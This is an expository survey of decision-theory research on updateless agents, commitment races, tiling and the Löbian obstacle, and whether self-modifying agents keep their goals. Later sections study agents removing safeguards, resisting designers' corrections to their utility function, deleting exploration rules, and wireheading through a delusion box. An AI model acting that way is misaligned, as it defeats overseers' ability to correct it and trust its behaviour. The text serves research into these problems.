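Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions that might carry knowledge over from small sentences to large ones. The first is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. The second, suggested by Soto, is that an agent that believes a general claim should believe each instance of it to the same extent, even when the instance is too long for the market to price. The group conjectures, but has not proved, that some version of these conditions would make UDT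 1.0 usable for an agent that is uncertain about its own computations.

### Giving up the use of information

An ordinary Bayesian expects to gain from free information. Without looking outside, the walker with the umbrella expects a utility of 5. If she looks first, she leaves the umbrella at home when the sky is clear and takes it otherwise, so she expects 0.45 × 6.67 + 0.55 × 5 = 5.75. An agent who refuses to update also gains the extra 0.75, because "leave it if the sky is clear, otherwise take it" is the best policy from her prior. In the mugging, an updateless agent has an advantage, because she keeps to the better policy after learning how the coin landed.

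This defence assumes that her prior covers everything she might find out and leads to sensible choices in each case. Soto objects in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of *trapped priors*. An agent has a trapped prior if its early beliefs lead it to a policy that later evidence cannot correct.

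One reply is that the prior can allow for its own gaps, for example by favoring policies that keep the agent open to surprises. That helps, but any prior is limited, and it will probably cover much less than the agent would need to know to commit itself permanently. Demski has also worked on "open-minded" updatelessness, in which the agent tries to do what is best according to a prior that it does not yet fully know.

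### Rivals who also commit early

UDT can recommend carrying out a threat even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that she will hunt down Bob and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge. Once Bob has stolen something, a causal agent does not take revenge. But if Bob steals from vengeful people 2% of the time and from forgiving people 60% of the time, Alice loses an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 with a policy of revenge and 0.6 × 10 = 6 with a policy of forgiveness. An updateless Alice therefore takes revenge.

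Trouble starts when Bob reasons the same way. For example, suppose two updateless agents are dividing 10 dollars, and each needs a policy for what to do if the other demands 7. It can give in and take 3, or insist on 7 itself, in which case neither gets anything. Each believes there is an 80% chance that the other will predict its policy, demanding 7 if the policy is to give in and settling for 3 if the policy is to insist. Each believes there is a 20% chance that the other will demand 7 regardless. Giving in earns 3 in both cases, while insisting earns 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 on average.

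Both therefore insist, and both get nothing. An agent that updated would see that the other was not going to back down, and would take the 3 dollars. The updateless agent's prior is trapped, in the sense that this evidence does not change its policy. It stands firm for the same reason that it pays Omega, because it accepts a loss in the present case in exchange for a gain in a case that did not occur.

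This is an example of a *commitment race*, in which each side wants to commit before the other, and so before it has had time to learn or think. Some of Soto's readers argued that updatelessness solves the problem, because races happen when agents treat accurate information about a rival as a danger, which an updateless agent doesn't need to do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate on an outcome that neither could improve for itself without hurting the other.

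Soto doubts both claims. Updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, and he knows of no convincing argument that their priors would converge. Dai also wrote in 2023 that he wasn't sure UDT was on the right track. Demski still finds it appealing, but in *Coherent Care* he says he isn't arguing for it as the perfect decision theory.

A commenter on Soto's post suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly about a rival before committing. However, it would refuse to pay in the mathematical version of the mugging once it had calculated the digit of π. The commenter thought such cases would be rare, and that an agent that saw one coming could build another agent to pay on its behalf.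 It would have to do this before calculating the digit.

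## Trusting a successor whose decisions cannot be predicted

An agent that builds another agent to pay Omega on its behalf has to trust the second agent to pay. Similarly, an agent that edits its own program has to trust the edited program, which will make the later decisions. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) calls the agent that makes the change the *predecessor* and the resulting agent the *successor*. The successor is usually the same agent at a later time. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties avoid changing them. The name comes from tiles repeating across a floor.

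Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. An agent that could only make random changes to its successor might leave it alone, but still want to replace it with a better program if it could. Their interest is partly practical, since an AI system might remove its safeguards if it preferred not to have them. They also use tiling to test decision theories. Causal decision theory fails because a causal agent would rewrite itself to prepare for Newcomb's problem.

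### The Vingean principle

A predecessor could check a very simple successor by working out everything it would do, but it couldn't do this for a successor meant to be cleverer or better informed, because it would need the successor's abilities or information to predict its decisions. The programmers of a strong chess engine cannot predict its moves, but they expect it to beat them because they know how it selects them.

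In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) turned this into a requirement, the *Vingean principle*. An account of tiling must allow for a predecessor that cannot predict its successor's decisions and so has to base its trust on more abstract reasoning about what the successor is like. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is for writers to say what a character much more intelligent than themselves would do.

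The principle matters even for an agent that never edits its program, because whenever it postpones a decision, it relies on a future self that will have seen and calculated things it has not.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, made up of arithmetic and some facts about its surroundings. It takes an action $b$ only if T proves $b \to G$, meaning that if it takes the action, the goal will be achieved. The agent is considering building a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. Assume for simplicity that the successor is harmless if it does nothing.

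1. To build the successor, the predecessor must prove that doing so leads to G.
2. It doesn't know which action the successor will take. But it knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor takes $b$, then T proves $b \to G$. In symbols, the successor takes $b$ only if $\Box(b \to G)$.
3. It needs to show that if the successor takes $b$, G really will follow. So it has to get from $\Box(b \to G)$ to $b \to G$, for every action the successor might take.
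4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$ only if it already proves $b \to G$.
5. The predecessor therefore has to prove for itself that each action it cannot rule out would be safe, which amounts to checking the successor's decisions in advance.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The successor makes no mistakes that the predecessor would not make. The predecessor still cannot approve it without doing the successor's work itself, because no consistent theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

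A predecessor can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T if the predecessor uses a stronger theory, $T_1$, which consists of T plus every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". But that successor cannot approve another one that uses T, and the predecessor could not have approved a successor that used $T_1$. The same construction produces $T_2$ from $T_1$, $T_3$ from $T_2$, and so on. An agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can therefore have a hundred generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before. The last has to check any further successor action by action.

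Starting with a theory that contains every $T_n$ doesn't help much. An agent with this theory can approve a successor that uses $T_n$ for any $n$, even a billion, but it must choose $n$ when it builds the successor, and that choice fixes the number of generations that can follow. We could extend the hierarchy using Cantor's infinite ordinals, but every line of successors would still end, because any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

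### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions in which the line of successors need not end. One uses an infinite descending sequence of theories $S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots$, in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor using the next. In one version, $S_n$ consists of arithmetic plus every sentence of the form "if $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then if $S_{n+1}$ proves φ, φ is true". ZFC is the standard set of axioms for mathematics. A routine calculation can determine whether a particular number encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so the trust holds at every step of the sequence.

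However, each of these theories proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. If no number encoded a contradiction in ZFC, the trust would go on forever, and a version of Löb's argument derives a contradiction from endless trust of this kind. This argument can be carried out within each theory, so each proves that such a number exists. Their proofs that something never happens are still reliable, provided ZFC is consistent, but their proofs that something will eventually happen are not. An agent that believes the latter may leave a task to its successors forever, a problem known as the procrastination paradox.

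In the other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, every generation uses the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves that κ has a property, and κ is greater than zero, an agent may conclude that κ − 1 has it too. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the goal will be met for the next κ steps.

Suppose a successor will act tomorrow with a proof that the goal will be met for κ steps from then. Today's agent can conclude only that the goal will be met for κ − 1 steps from tomorrow. Adding today's step makes κ, which is all today's agent needs to prove.

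The theory is consistent because its extra axioms hold trivially when κ is 0, and if they hold for one value of κ, they hold for the next. The agent never proves that its goal will be met forever, but an outside observer can see that its proofs work for every value of κ. The construction also works only for goals that can be assessed step by step, such as keeping a reactor below a certain temperature, not for goals to be achieved at some unspecified time.

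In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor suggests that the predecessor prove only that there will be proofs of safety in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The predecessor can do this because a successor that acts only on proofs will have one whenever it acts. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent trusting a copy of itself with future decisions. He credits Giles, a LessWrong contributor, with suggesting the idea thirteen years earlier.

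Löb's theorem prevents an agent from concluding in general that whatever it can prove is true. Payor's approach avoids this by leaving that conclusion to someone outside who trusts the theory. This makes it more important that the theory is correct about which proofs exist. For example, arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it proves that every sentence has a proof. An agent using this theory could show that any successor would have a proof of safety. Payor expects the approach to be brittle.

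### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor will succeed. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof of the theorem relies on the fact that if a system proves A and "if A then B", it also proves B. If we replace "provable" with "at least 99% likely", this step fails, because someone who is 99% confident of each premise may be only 98% confident of B.

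Self-reference still causes trouble for an agent that knows its own credences exactly. Such an agent can't consistently assign a credence to a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 50%. Whatever credence it assigned, it could work out from that credence whether the sentence was true, and the answer would contradict the credence.

A logical inductor avoids this contradiction because it can estimate its own prices only approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of such sentences, one for each day. The inductor's price for the day's sentence approaches 50%, but its estimates don't settle which side of 50% the price is on. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove two results about the inductor's trust in its later beliefs, both of which hold only in the limit and for sequences of sentences that an efficient program can write down.

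The simpler result is that the inductor approximately meets the constraint that still applied to radical probabilists: today's price matches today's expectation of the price on any chosen later day. The stronger result concerns cases in which the inductor will become confident. Let $f(n)$ be a day after day $n$, let $p$ be a probability, and let $I$ be a quantity that is 1 if the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is clearly above $p$ and 0 if it is $p$ or less, with a gradual change in between. Then

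$$\mathbb{E}_n[\varphi_n \cdot I] \gtrsim p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n[I]$$

where $\varphi_n$ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the error in the inequality shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows. For example, suppose the inductor thinks there is a 20% chance that its later price for a conjecture will be clearly above 90%. Then it must give a probability of at least about 18% to this happening *and* the conjecture being true. In effect, it believes that if it is going to be more than 90% confident of something, that thing is at least 90% likely. It does not need to know what it will learn in the meantime, so this kind of trust satisfies the Vingean principle.

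A proof-based agent cannot have the corresponding belief about everything it might prove. The theorem covers only beliefs, but a successor also makes decisions. An agent may expect its later estimates to be accurate and still doubt that they will favour the action it would want now. A causal agent facing Newcomb's problem has this doubt, even if its future self will be right about every fact. To show that an agent trusts its later decisions, we also need assumptions about its decision rule.

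### Effective policies and fair problems

Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that use UDT. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to certain later observations. Each such action has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is the robot pretending to do so.

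Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it will pay Omega on Friday, and to refuse Omega on Friday unless something forces it to pay. We can describe the same behaviour without self-modification: the robot pretends to rewire itself on Monday and pays on Friday. In general, if a policy π responds to an observation $o$ with a self-modifying action $a$, we can remove the modification as follows:

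$$\text{elim}(\pi, o, a)(o') = \begin{cases} \hat{a} & \text{if } o' = o \\ a' & \text{if } a \text{ forces the response } a' \text{ to } o' \\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the twin of $a$. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions are left gives the *effective policy*, $\text{eff}(\pi)$. Demski and colleagues assume that the process always ends and that the order of the steps doesn't matter. This rules out endless loops of modification and modifications that race to overwrite each other. They also assume that a modification always works.

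No theorem about tiling can hold in every environment, because an environment could penalize agents for staying the same. The proofs therefore need a *fairness assumption*. It is fair to penalize an agent for walking east, because it could have walked in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues' version, Policy Fairness, requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. The robot therefore expects to do equally well whether it rewires itself or pretends to and then pays.

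### Theorems for UDT 1.1 and UDT 1.0

The theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, follows almost immediately. Any policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy that involves none, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification, and UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer one.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. The agent chooses all its actions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Even if it repeats the calculation each time it acts, it does not reason about its other selves in any significant way. The theorem does not meet the Vingean principle, because the predecessor has already chosen the successor's response to every observation.

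UDT 1.0 chooses each action without knowing how it will choose the others, so it has to trust its later decisions. But if it expects to press the wrong one of the red and green buttons, it has a good reason to modify itself. One way to exclude such cases is to assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in it looks at least as good as the action the agent actually takes at that point. Now suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. The agent's effective policy is just as good as its actual one, so the action's harmless twin must look at least as good as the action itself, which contradicts the strict preference.

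That proof is also very short, for a similar reason. Demski and colleagues call its assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They wanted a theorem in which the agent reaches this conclusion by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five others. Consider an agent that has observed $o$ and could take a self-modifying action $a_m$, which would force it to respond to another observation $\bar{o}$ with the action $\bar{a}$.

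- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Taking $a_m$ has the same expected utility as taking its twin $\hat{a}_m$ and also responding to $\bar{o}$ with $\bar{a}$.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent considers all pairs consisting of an action now and an action at $\bar{o}$. It expects to do at least as well if its action at $\bar{o}$ is "whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it would with the best pair it could name.
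- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best action at $\bar{o}$, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 selects, though it may not know which action that is.

$V(a)$ is the expected utility of taking $a$ now, and $V(a, a')$ is the expected utility of taking $a$ now and $a'$ at $\bar{o}$. β is the description "whichever action at $\bar{o}$ belongs to the best pair", and α is the description "whichever action at $\bar{o}$ is best considered alone". Every maximum over $a$ below excludes self-modifying actions.

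$$\begin{aligned} V(a_m) &= V(\hat{a}_m, \bar{a}) \\ &\leq \max_a V(a, \bar{a}) \\ &\leq \max_{a'} \max_a V(a, a') \\ &\leq \max_a V(a, \beta) \\ &= \max_a V(a, \alpha) \\ &= \max_a V(a) \end{aligned}$$

The equality on the first line follows from Fine-Grained Fairness. The second line holds because the twin is one of the actions in the maximum, and the third because $\bar{a}$ is one of the possible actions at $\bar{o}$. Faith in Joint Argmax then lets the agent replace the best action it could name with a description of that action. Action Coordination changes this to a description of what UDT 1.0 will select. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will take whatever UDT 1.0 selects, so the description adds no information and can be removed. The self-modifying action is therefore no better than the best action that leaves the agent as it is.

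This argument does meet the Vingean principle, because the agent never works out what it will do at $\bar{o}$. It compares forcing a particular action with leaving the choice to a procedure it understands, and finds that forcing the action gains it nothing.

### How omniscience returns

Faith in Joint Argmax is a much stronger assumption than it may appear, because an agent with limited computing power may be unsure whether its own maximising procedure will pick an action that achieves the maximum. Suppose the agent values its best action today, combined with a specific action on Friday, at 8. It expects to make Friday's choice by a long calculation that might miss something, so it values "whatever I choose on Friday" at only 7. It would gain 1 by modifying itself now to take the specific action on Friday.

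To rule this out, the agent's estimate for the unknown choice must be at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, because although the agent doesn't have to know its future actions, it has to estimate their value as well as if it did. A logically omniscient agent meets this condition easily, because it already knows the result of every calculation.

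The assumption also excludes cases where self-modification is sensible. If the agent in the example is likely to make a mistake on Friday, its distrust is justified. A bounded agent should sometimes make a decision while it has time to think and prevent a more hurried future self from reconsidering it.

The nested estimates are also difficult because they require the agent to assign probabilities to facts about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues point to a framework, developed by Paul Christiano and others in 2013, in which such reasoning need not lead to contradictions. Using the framework would improve the theorem, but no computer can run it. Demski and colleagues' unfinished plan for a more realistic result builds on Eisenstat's version of logical induction instead.

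### Errors that vanish on average

An online draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption by letting the agent learn from repeated decisions. It is on the website of Ed, a mathematics doctoral student who gives only a first name. The draft is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025. It shows no sign of peer review, so its theorems deserve more caution than the published results it builds on.

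The draft opens with the case where Faith in Joint Argmax is wrong by some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once in its chain of inequalities, and no later step magnifies the error, so the advantage of self-modification is at most ε. In the Friday example, ε is 1, which is also the most the agent could gain by wiring in its choice.

The draft then uses the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues to show that the error shrinks with experience. These agents learn by testing hypotheses that promise certain rewards. For each pair of actions, some hypothesis recommends the pair and promises slightly less than the pair yields on average. Tests never discredit this hypothesis, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it, and the agent's estimate of its own reward rises to roughly the best pair's average reward. Since the agent does not overestimate its rewards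 in the long run, its actual rewards must rise to that level too, and the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

The agent can also be wrong about which action is best, which affects the last two steps of the chain. The draft bounds these errors by the probability the agent assigns to such a mistake, and argues that they vanish on average too. This requires the agent's estimates to track the true values and its credences to be well calibrated, but only for the questions it uses to compare actions.

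The draft keeps Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness. For its main result it also makes three assumptions about the structure of the problem:

- **Branch independence.** The probability that the agent takes a given action on one occasion does not depend on what it does on the other.
- **A dominant action.** Some action that is not self-modifying is best now, whatever the agent does on the other occasion.
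- **Action-Coordination Honesty.** The action with the highest true value now is not self-modifying.

The last of these premises is very close to the conclusion. It already ensures that the agent has no reason to modify itself, and the theorem then shows that a learning agent will come to see this.

An example in the draft shows why a dominant action isn't enough without branch independence. The agent chooses between A and B now, and between C and D on another occasion, with these rewards:

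| | C on the other occasion | D on the other occasion |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better in both columns. But if the agent expects to choose D whenever it chooses A, and C whenever it chooses B, then A is worth 0.2 to it and B 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's other choice in place of the prediction. Branch independence therefore excludes the kind of correlation that updateless decision theory was designed to handle.

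The draft offers two ways to do without it. The first is to require that the action the agent takes be the best response to every action on the other occasion. The agent can check this condition for itself, but the guarantee then covers only situations that satisfy the condition, and these may not include the one with the highest reward. This version also retains Action-Coordination Honesty.

The other way is for the agent to commit itself to exploring. It tries every pair of actions infinitely often, in a shrinking fraction of rounds, and learns what each pair is worth. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a self-modification is worth no more than the matching pair of ordinary actions. The agent has tried that pair, so it can learn the value of the modification without carrying it out. This version drops all three structural assumptions and seems the most informative result in the draft. However, it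 needs a recurring decision and rewards whose averages stay constant. In particular, a pair of actions must yield the same reward whether the agent takes it as an experiment or as a settled policy, which was not true for the security guard who stole at random.

Even if the average gain from self-modification falls to zero, the agent may still strictly prefer to modify itself in infinitely many rounds. Suppose it gains 1 by doing so in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in other rounds. After 10,000 rounds it has gained 100, an average of 0.01 per round, and the average keeps falling. But the rounds in which it gains never stop coming, and one lasting modification could be enough to remove the property that was supposed to tile from agent to successor.

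### Changes outside the theorems

An agent that satisfies every assumption may still modify itself, because the theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for doing so. Under the fairness assumptions, rewiring its circuits and pretending to rewire them have exactly the same expected utility, so the decision rule permits either. If modification even slightly reduced expected utility, the agent would pretend instead.

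Fairness also excludes some of the usual reasons for self-modification. A bounded agent might rewrite its program to run faster, but this brings no benefit in the model. A policy there only specifies which action follows each observation, and the agent can carry out any available policy without using up time or other resources on computation. Russell and Subramanian's example of a machine with a deadline shows how much the time spent thinking can matter. An agent in that position could strictly prefer a faster version of itself, and the theorems would not apply to it.

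An agent may also modify itself to convince someone else. Suppose a rival will sign a contract only with a robot whose circuits make it keep its promises. The robot might intend to keep them anyway, but the rival may find a circuit much easier to check than an intention. If the rival inspects the circuits, the robot does better by really rewiring itself than by pretending to, even though its other behaviour is the same in both cases. The problem is therefore unfair in the sense of the theorems.

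Demski and colleagues think they can relax Limited Self-Modification considerably, but expect some limit to remain, especially for agents that learn. A modification that is permanent, or that starts an endless chain of further modifications, affects infinitely many later decisions. At any finite time the agent has seen the results of only some of them, so it cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

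## Whether an agent that can change its goals will keep them

The tiling theorems concern whether an agent would change how it makes decisions, with each change evaluated by a fixed utility function. But an agent that can rewrite its program could also rewrite its utility function. For instance, a chess program might replace the goal of winning, which is hard, with one that is satisfied whatever happens on the board.

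### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will tend to avoid changing its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still pursues it, so giving up the goal is usually a mistake by the agent's present standards. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a human example. A man holding a syringe of an addictive drug foresees that as an addict he would neglect the health, family, friends and work he cares about now, so he rejects the drug.

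The argument needs several premises:

- The agent judges possible futures by the goals it has now, even if it would have other goals by then.
- It foresees how a change of goals would alter its later behaviour.
- It reliably chooses the option it judges best.
- Its goals affect the world only through its actions. Someone whom a rival will pay for sincerely changing her mind may have a good reason to change it.

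Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved the argument as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They also worked out what happens to agents that judge a change by the goals they will have after it, or that fail to foresee its effects.

### Three ways to evaluate a change of goals

In their model, an agent's action at step $t$ combines a move in the world, such as a chess move, with the choice of a utility function $u_{t+1}$ to guide the agent at the next step. The agent can choose the utility function it already has. In a variant, it chooses its next policy directly. In both versions, the agent can make any modification it has a name for at any time, and it knows which of its actions modify it.

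The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes each step count for less than the one before, so total utility cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Everitt and colleagues also assume that modifications affect utility and the agent's observations only through what the agent does afterwards.

An agent might evaluate its options in any of three ways. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if it would still be following its present policy. A *realistic* agent also scores by its present utility function, and predicts its later moves from what it will actually have become. In symbols,

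$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}\Big], \qquad Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big], \qquad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ is the average over futures in which the agent follows its present policy for all later moves, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ is the average over futures in which the modified agent makes those moves. Each utility function scores the history up to step $k$.

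Suppose a program plays one game of chess at each step, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so the most it can get in total is 10. It wins 60% of its games when it tries, so keeping its goal is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. During the present game, it discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. If it ran the command, all moves would be equally good under the new function, so suppose it would then play carelessly and win 5% of its games.

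| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step after the replacement, so by its own measure it gets the maximum. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games however it modifies itself. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the present game and 0.05 from each later one, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.05. Any of the three would actually get 1.05 by the program's original standard if it made the replacement.

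Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always an optimal policy, because it gives the maximum value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, after any history. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later moves. After switching, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, or might not even care whether someone turns it off.

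For an ignorant agent, no modification changes the value of a policy. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid self-modification, and may damage itself by accident. Agents designed with a Cartesian boundary, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense.

The theorem for realistic agents is the one that supports Omohundro. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the *original* utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has behaved optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so choosing this successor would lower the expected value of its present goal. Keeping the initial policy would be strictly better, so a perfect maximiser keeps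 it.

The theorem allows a realistic agent to make changes that don't affect its choices, such as rewriting its program to run faster or halving all its utilities. The theorem covers only situations that arise, so a successor might also be programmed to behave badly in circumstances it will never meet. An earlier version of the theorem showed only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of the ignorant agent.

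Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because its value function is defined as the original utility it will actually obtain. The hedonistic and ignorant agents are also perfect maximisers, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing that perfect maximisation is not enough to make an agent keep its goal.

### The delusion box

A realistic chess program keeps its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it might still tamper with the chessboard program. If its utility depends on the result shown on the screen, a false report of a win gives it as much utility as a real win.

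Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this possibility in 2011 with an imaginary device called a delusion box. At each step, the agent can give the box a short program that alters its observations before they reach it. The idea comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains, now called wireheading.

Hibbard summarises Ring and Orseau's conclusions about four kinds of agent. A reinforcement learner, whose utility is the reward it receives, will use the box. Suppose it assigns probability $P$ to the box existing and, if the box exists, would average a reward of 0.6 per step without using it. The box would give it a reward of 1, so the expected reward from using the box is at least $P$ per step. The expected reward from not using it is at most $0.6P + (1 - P)$, since the reward could be as high as 1 in a world without a box.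 Using the box is therefore better once $P$ exceeds about 0.71, and if the box exists, the agent can push $P$ close to 1 by exploring.

The same goes for an agent whose goal is to observe some particular event, because the box can show it the event. An agent that wants to predict its observations will also use the box, since it can program the box to make them as predictable as it likes. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers histories it considered improbable. A program it wrote itself is unlikely to surprise it, so it has a reason to keep observing the world. But few designers would want to give an agent that goal, and Hibbard warns that such an agent might harm people in pursuing it.

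### Goals defined on a model of the world

Hibbard's own proposal starts from how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them to be reasonably happy. He is judging the dogs in his mental model of the house, which he has built from past observations. A film about happy dogs would not change his judgement, because he knows films are make-believe.

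He suggests defining an agent's utility function in the same way. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment, in which the environment passes through a series of hidden states $z$. Its utility function $u_q$ then scores those states, and the agent averages over the ones that might lie behind its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In one of his examples, the world contains a value that is either true or false. The value is reset at random every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the value one step ahead. It can also overwrite its own observations. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average utility of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the value and is right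 only half the time, so it leaves them alone. An agent with a utility of 1 for matching what it *observes* would overwrite its observations, because it could write in its own prediction and score 1 at every step.

Hibbard also describes an agent that has to match a value it never observes and can only infer. He puts its success rate at 99% if it keeps watching and 50% if it deludes itself. (By his own equations it should do slightly better. The hidden value is always the previous value of something the agent can see, so by watching it could be right every time.)

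The argument depends on the world being unpredictable. If the agent could learn a perfect model of a deterministic world, it would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard replies that our universe is random enough to make continued observation worthwhile. The utility function must also refer to something in the agent's learned model. "John Smith is healthy" is useless as a goal unless the model contains something recognisable as John Smith and his health, and an agent that revises its concepts may have to revise its goals too.

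### When the present goal is the wrong one

An agent's model is only an approximation, so a utility function defined on it is too. The agent ought to update both as it learns more. But it chooses its actions by its current utility function, and by that standard it may judge the next update harmful. Hibbard points out that it might therefore delete the part of its program that makes the updates. Stuart Armstrong calls one form of this problem *motivated value selection*.

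Everitt and colleagues list similar difficulties for realistic agents. If the designers specified the initial utility function incorrectly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If it is supposed to learn its values gradually by changing its utility function, it will have an incentive to stop learning them. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore at random, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. In each case the agent behaves as Omohundro predicted, against its designers' wishes.

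One of Hibbard's remedies uses two agents. The first observes people and learns a model of the world but takes no actions, and the second then acts on a utility function computed from that model. Hibbard prefers a more general approach that also addresses the difficulty behind the Vingean principle, which is that a realistic agent cannot work out in advance what a more powerful successor would do.

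Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes an agent that learns from its own record instead. At each step, it records how much discounted utility has followed each of its earlier actions and treats these figures as additional observations. Its model of the world must then account for them, so it becomes partly a model of the agent. To choose an action, the agent uses the model to predict what figure is likely to follow. Similarly, people can use the records of existing chess programs to estimate how well a program that searched more moves ahead would play, before anyone builds it.

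This could be circular, because the recorded figures depend on the utility function, the utility function depends on the model, and the model depends on the figures. Hibbard avoids the circularity by using a utility function based on the model from an earlier step. His agent needs no assumptions about what it will turn into, but its predictions are only as good as its experience, and an agent that has never replaced its goal has no record of what happens afterwards.

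### Small errors that grow

It is tempting to suppose that an almost perfect realistic agent would lose almost nothing by being able to modify itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this depends on how the agent falls short. They use the model of Everitt and colleagues and study four imperfections:

- An *ε-optimizer* may choose an option whose expected utility is up to ε below that of the best one.
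- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent has probabilities for its next observation that are wrong by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

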